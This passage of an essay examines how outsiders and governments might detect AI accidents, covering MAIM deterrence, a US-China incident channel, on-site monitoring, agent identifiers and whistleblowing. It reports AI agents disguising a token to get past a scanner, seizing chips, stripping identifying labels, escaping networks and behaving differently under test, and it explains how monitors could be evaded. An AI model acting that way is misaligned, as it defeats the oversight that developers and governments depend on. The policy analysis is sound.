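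Outsiders can notice a shelved release only if they were expecting the product. OpenAI explained why it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Without an explanation, customers would find it hard to tell a safety problem from a commercial decision, because a company can also drop a model that performs badly, costs too much to run or has a better successor.

Resignations are also ambiguous. Researchers leave for better pay, to start companies or because they disagree with their employer's policies. Several departures from one safety team would be stronger evidence than a single one, but colleagues often follow each other to a new job, so each further departure adds less evidence. A former employee's account of what happened would usually be stronger evidence than the resignation.

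No clear case is known in which outsiders used signs like these to identify an accident in 2026 before a company announced it or an insider leaked it. The closest is DseWiki, whose server logs recorded visits by people connected with OpenAI, but the researchers had already found the agents' messages there.

Intelligence agencies may have interpreted a training pause correctly, but they would probably keep both their successes and their mistakes secret, so the public cannot calculate how often such judgments are right.

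### Why governments would want to see inside

Some strategists think a government might attack a rival's AI project because of what it believes is happening inside the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what would happen if a country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That country might use the system to dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

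"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would sabotage a country's AI project before the country could use it to gain dominance or lose control of it. Their methods could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage each country from racing ahead, which requires countries to know roughly what the others are doing. The proposal relies heavily on espionage for this, although it also calls for more transparency.

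Critics doubt that countries could see enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same equipment. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, that the work is spread across many laboratories, and that spying on a project is hard to distinguish from stealing its technology.

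Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether rivals would recognize the threshold of superintelligence in time. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects that the red lines that would trigger sabotage are unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They point to fully automated AI research as a red line. They argue that rivals would have time to respond, because in most projections such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think that red lines can start out vague and become clearer as governments talk, and that inspections could eventually supplement spying.

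The first reply is fair, but it doesn't make anything easier to see. The point about timing applies better to a long research program than to an accident. A rival with a good informant might well learn over several months that a company had automated its research, but would be much less likely to learn within hours that the company had lost control of a model.

### The cost of being wrong

A government that acted on weak evidence would usually be acting on a false alarm. In the invented example, two independent signs gave an 11 percent chance of an accident, so about eight out of nine attacks would hit a project that had not had one. An attack would make sense only if the harm it prevented when there had been an accident was more than eight times the harm each mistaken attack caused.

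In Arnold's example of such a mistake, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. Arnold worries more that governments might consider a missed threat so disastrous that they would accept many false alarms. Each side might then attack early because it expected the other to do the same.

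An accident could also be mistaken for sabotage. Training runs often fail for reasons that nobody understands at first, which, as Hendrycks and colleagues recognize, makes sabotage harder to detect. For the same reason, engineers who find that a model has been corrupting their data may suspect a foreign government. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out. But the victim would still have to decide whether there had been an attack at all, and whether to retaliate.

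An accident that escaped could cause a more immediate crisis. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The victim's government might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on a way to warn each other about such cases, after an earlier attempt at talks failed. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated the American fear of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both governments became interested again in the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them.

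In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had agreed to talks on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House gave no starting date, and according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it remained unclear which incidents would qualify and what information the two sides would share.

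US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. They also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the incident channel is working yet.

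The channel could make an accident less likely to start a conflict, but only if someone first notices the accident and tells the government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Until they do, officials might fail to send a warning because they have not heard about the accident.

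The recipient might also doubt the message, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it included details the victim could check against its own records.

### Monitors inside the project

Detecting a contained accident would require better access to the project itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of monitoring that governments could use to enforce rules on large AI projects:

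- security features built into the chips
- network taps that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical effects, such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering

If the network taps and sensors were in place, a developer would first declare what its chips were doing. Inspectors could then rerun parts of that work on computers both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. They would also check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing inferred from the sensor readings.

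These checks could create a detectable sign where none exists today. If agents took over several thousand chips for their own purposes, their work would no longer match the declaration, even if the site's total power draw stayed the same. But the proposal is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a takeover that lasted a day might go unnoticed.

A training run that accidentally produced a deceptive model would pass the same checks, because the developer would have declared the run honestly and repeating the calculations would reproduce the fault. Baker and his co-authors therefore include separate tests of a model's properties, which might find the deception if the testers knew what to look for and the model did not behave differently during tests.

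Much of this technology still needed development in July 2025, when Baker and colleagues published their working paper. They expected that a determined developer could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until further research made them more secure. Two months later, Hendrycks and Khoja called the newer work on verification early but promising. It is unclear whether anyone has since tested a complete system at a large AI data center.

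Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could be useful sooner. They could read test results and security alerts, and ask engineers why they stopped using a model. An evaluator with that access might have learned of OpenAI's paused model weeks before the public did.

The company would still control much of what evaluators could see. When METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked them to cover only one week of it. Evaluators may also have to keep their findings confidential. They would help the public find out sooner only if they could choose what to investigate and were allowed to report what they found.

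Identifiers for agents would help with escaped accidents. An agent could attach a label to each request it made, signed with a secret code so that others could not forge it. A website's owner could then contact the developer if the agent misbehaved. A signed label would be much more reliable than the names on DseWiki or the "claude" label on the Tencent fleet's reports, which anyone could have written.

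But the agents that most need a label might be the least likely to keep it. OpenAI's model disguised a token to get past a scanner, and another agent might remove its label if websites blocked labeled traffic. The developer could add the label at the edge of its own network, where the agent would have less control over it. That would fail if the agent found another way out of the network or continued its work from a rented server. Most internet traffic would have no such label, so a missing one would not be suspicious.

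Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and Meta's case shows how quickly information from inside a company can reach the public. How well these programs work depends on how many people know about an accident and how willing they are to speak. If each person who knows has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent when 50 people know, but only about 10 percent when five do.

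### Does monitoring always need permission?

Fallout reached Forsmark without the Soviet government's cooperation, but outsiders can't install a power sensor at an AI company or read its test results unless the company lets them. Agent identifiers and the incident channel also depend on the organizations they are meant to help monitor. Detecting a contained AI accident, unlike detecting fallout, therefore largely depends on the cooperation of the organization involved.

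There are exceptions. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants or break into a company's network, though Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well these methods work. An employee can give documents to a reporter. If an agent escapes, the computers it reaches may keep records that its developer cannot erase.

A developer that had agreed to continuous monitoring could also find it hard to withdraw permission, because outsiders would notice immediately if it disconnected the sensors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. For AI, a lost signal would be weaker evidence if sensors often failed for ordinary reasons. A company that had never agreed to monitoring would have no sensors to disconnect, so an accident there would not produce this sign.
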